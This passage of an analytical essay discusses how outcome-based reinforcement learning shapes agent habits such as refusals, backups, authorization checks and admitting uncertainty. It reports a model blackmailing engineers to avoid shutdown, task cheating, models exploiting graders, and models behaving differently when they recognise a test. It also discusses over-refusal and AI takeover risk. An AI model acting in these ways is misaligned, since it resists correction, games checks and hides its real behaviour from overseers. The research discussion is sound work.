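Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) points out that the usual method applies one safety reward to the whole response, including the reasoning. The paper's method rewards the reasoning and the final answer separately, so that the model learns to think through a risky request before answering safely.

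An explicit early check seems to help agents. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compared agents that carried out a separate safety check with agents that had only a general space for reasoning. Both could refuse by calling a tool. Without the separate check, refusals of harmful tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.59, and performance on harmless tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.42.

### A precaution that rarely matters

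Suppose an agent can copy a database before changing it, and the copy prevents failure in 1% of episodes, so the decision effect is 0.01. If the agent otherwise passes half the time, the earlier formula gives 8 × 0.25/0.01² = 20,000 episodes per option to detect that effect. If the agent makes a copy half the time, the total is 40,000 episodes, or four training runs of the size Ma and colleagues used. If it makes a copy in only 5% of episodes, the total rises to about 210,000.

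Making the copy adds a turn every time, so its effect on episode length is much easier to detect. If episode lengths have a standard deviation of 3 turns, 8 × 3² = 72 episodes per option are enough to show a one-turn difference. When the reward penalizes length, the signal against making the copy is therefore much clearer than the faint signal for it.

When the trainer adds the two parts into one raw score, the direction of training depends on their net effect. A penalty of 0.02 per turn changes the copy's benefit of 0.01 into a net loss of 0.01, but a penalty of 0.001 would still leave the copy worthwhile.

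GRPO's division by the standard deviation can reverse even that. If all eight episodes in a group pass, their rewards differ only through the length penalty, and the division turns those differences into full-size weights however small the penalty is. In such a group, the average weight is about 0.33 lower for episodes with a copy than for episodes without one. In a group with both passes and fails, it is only about 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 higher. Training therefore discourages the copy overall once more than roughly 6% of groups are unanimous.

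An agent that has a 50% chance of passing each task produces unanimous groups in only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts. An agent that passes 90% of attempts on half the tasks and 10% on the rest has the same average, but 43% of its groups are unanimous. Assuming the length penalty also applies to failed episodes, this agent would learn to skip the copy even though the copy raises its expected score. Omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does, avoids this problem.

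A turn limit can have a similar effect even without an explicit penalty. If the extra turn makes 3% of episodes run out of turns, the copy lowers the pass rate by 2 points overall. Detecting that loss takes 5,000 episodes per option, a quarter of the number needed to detect the benefit alone.

I have found no experiment that tracks backups in this way, but pressure on length can overwhelm a task reward. One version of SWEET-RL did not divide the critic's score for a response by the response's length. The agent's replies got steadily shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%. CollabLLM's reward also penalized length, yet the model learned to ask more questions, presumably because their benefits outweighed the penalty.

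A pass/fail score also treats every failure alike, so losing all of a customer's records counts the same as ordering the wrong lamp. A developer could subtract 10 points for lost data. If the 1% of failures that a copy prevents all involve lost data, detecting the benefit would take about 530 episodes per option under raw scores. The developer could also make data loss more common in training. If a copy prevented failure in 20% of episodes, 50 episodes per option would be enough, but the agent might then make copies more often than real tasks justify.

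### Authorization and uncertainty

Checking authorization has the same problem when the grader scores only the final result, as in τ-bench. An agent that checks and finds it lacks permission may even fail a task it could have passed without checking.

Two Anthropic reports are consistent with this pressure, though neither isolates outcome training as the cause. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operates a computer. In an April risk report, Anthropic says that earlier versions of another model were willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and it lists safer training environments among its mitigations.

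The evidence on cheating is more direct. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis of the model's internals found that "task cheating" increased more during post-training than any other kind of misbehaviour. The analysis traced at least some of post-training's effects to particular sources. Post-training includes more than outcome rewards, so the comparison with the base model doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

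Outcome-based training should favor guessing over admitting ignorance if a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. An agent that says it doesn't know gets 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average. Adding "I'm unsure" to an answer doesn't change its score, so whether the agent expresses doubt when it answers should depend more on earlier training than on outcome training. Surio and colleagues found premature answers after GRPO training, which fits this account, but they didn't measure stated confidence.

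### The case for earlier training

Researchers disagree about which stage of training most affects a model's dispositions. Some hold that pretraining and early tuning set most of them, and that alignment work should focus on those stages. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives some of the strongest evidence for this view.

In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of trials to avoid being shut down. Anthropic considered whether faulty rewards had taught the behaviour, or whether it came from the pretrained model and later training hadn't removed it. The company now thinks the behaviour came largely from the pretrained model. Most of its alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chat without tools. When it ran a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

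The content of the training examples mattered a great deal. Training on responses in which the model resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include reasoning about the model's values reduced it to 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

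Anthropic also tested whether such differences survive reinforcement learning. It prepared several versions of a small model with different training data, then trained them all further. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. But the rewards in this test targeted harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that good dispositions would survive rewards that favor misbehavior.

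Inherited dispositions may also pass to later models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies keep successful reasoning traces from one model and use them to train the next. Selecting traces for success doesn't remove habits unrelated to success, so the next model can learn them too. Forethought expects that developers can correct obvious, narrow habits with new data, but thinks broad attitudes could be harder to change.

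Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) supports the same conclusion with a theoretical argument. It argues that reward strengthens some of an agent's tendencies, and that the agent needn't come to want reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot might later learn that a button delivers the reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to press it.

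Turner also argues that selecting for high reward doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues reward, just as natural selection didn't produce people who care only about spreading their genes. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't provide that guarantee either, because they assume more exploration than real agents ever achieve.

The essay doesn't analyse language models in detail, but it acknowledges that pretraining changes the starting point. Pretraining text discusses rewards and graders, so a language model can reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, which can reinforce that reasoning. A model can also learn to cheat on tests without valuing reward for its own sake, so frequent cheating doesn't refute the essay. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for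 many reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### The case for reward selection

The opposing view is that selection by reward will override inherited dispositions as training gets longer and models become more capable. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a stark version of this warning in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the underlying worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the way they are graded.

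In an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

The credit argument strengthens this worry in one respect, because gaming a grader is unusually easy to learn from outcomes. Suppose a trick raises the pass rate from 50% to 95%, and the starting model tries it once in 1,000 episodes, or about ten times in a run of 10,000. If we treat the run as one large sample, the signal-to-noise ratio for the trick is about 2.8, compared with only 1.0 for the database copy, which the agent makes in half of all episodes. If many tasks use the same kind of grader, the trick also helps on all of them. The gradient toward the trick also grows as the agent uses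 it more often.

The main obstacle to learning the trick is that the model may never try it. If the starting model would use it once in 100,000 episodes, a run of 10,000 episodes would probably never include it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point about current models, many of which probably finish training without learning certain cheats that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

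That essay combines the two views by treating a model as a collection of patterns that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it produces earn reward, but the result also depends on what pretraining made likely. The four questions help identify which behaviours reward is likely to affect. An agent may copy a database as a precaution mostly because of earlier training, yet exploit tests mostly because of reward.

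### What the credit argument can't settle

The balance depends on how much training developers do. If an agent chooses each of two options half the time and passes 50% of episodes, 10,000 episodes are enough to detect a difference in pass rate of about 2 percentage points, and a million are enough to detect 0.2 points. The larger run could teach the agent to copy the database, if no other pressure discouraged it. It would also include about ten uses of a trick that the model tries once in 100,000 episodes. More training therefore gives reward more control over both useful precautions and rare exploits, and the credit argument alone isn't enough to predict whether the model will be safer.

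Outcome training also can't identify an agent's motives, because motives that lead to the same actions in training earn the same reward, as in Geodesic's simulation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* suggests that an AI's motives might be shaped mainly by its own reflection, which the behavioral selection model leaves out. Earlier training, spillover and chance could also affect which motive an agent ends up with, so a lack of direct credit doesn't show that its original motive survived.

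Developers also select models by testing them, and tests can examine early decisions directly. To estimate how often an agent asks about an unclear request, a developer needs only its first responses. A hundred first responses give the rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the next twenty turns add no noise. Developers can therefore reject a model with bad early habits, even if outcome training could never have corrected them.

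But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. If so, repeated testing could favour models that ask careful questions only when the situation looks like a test.
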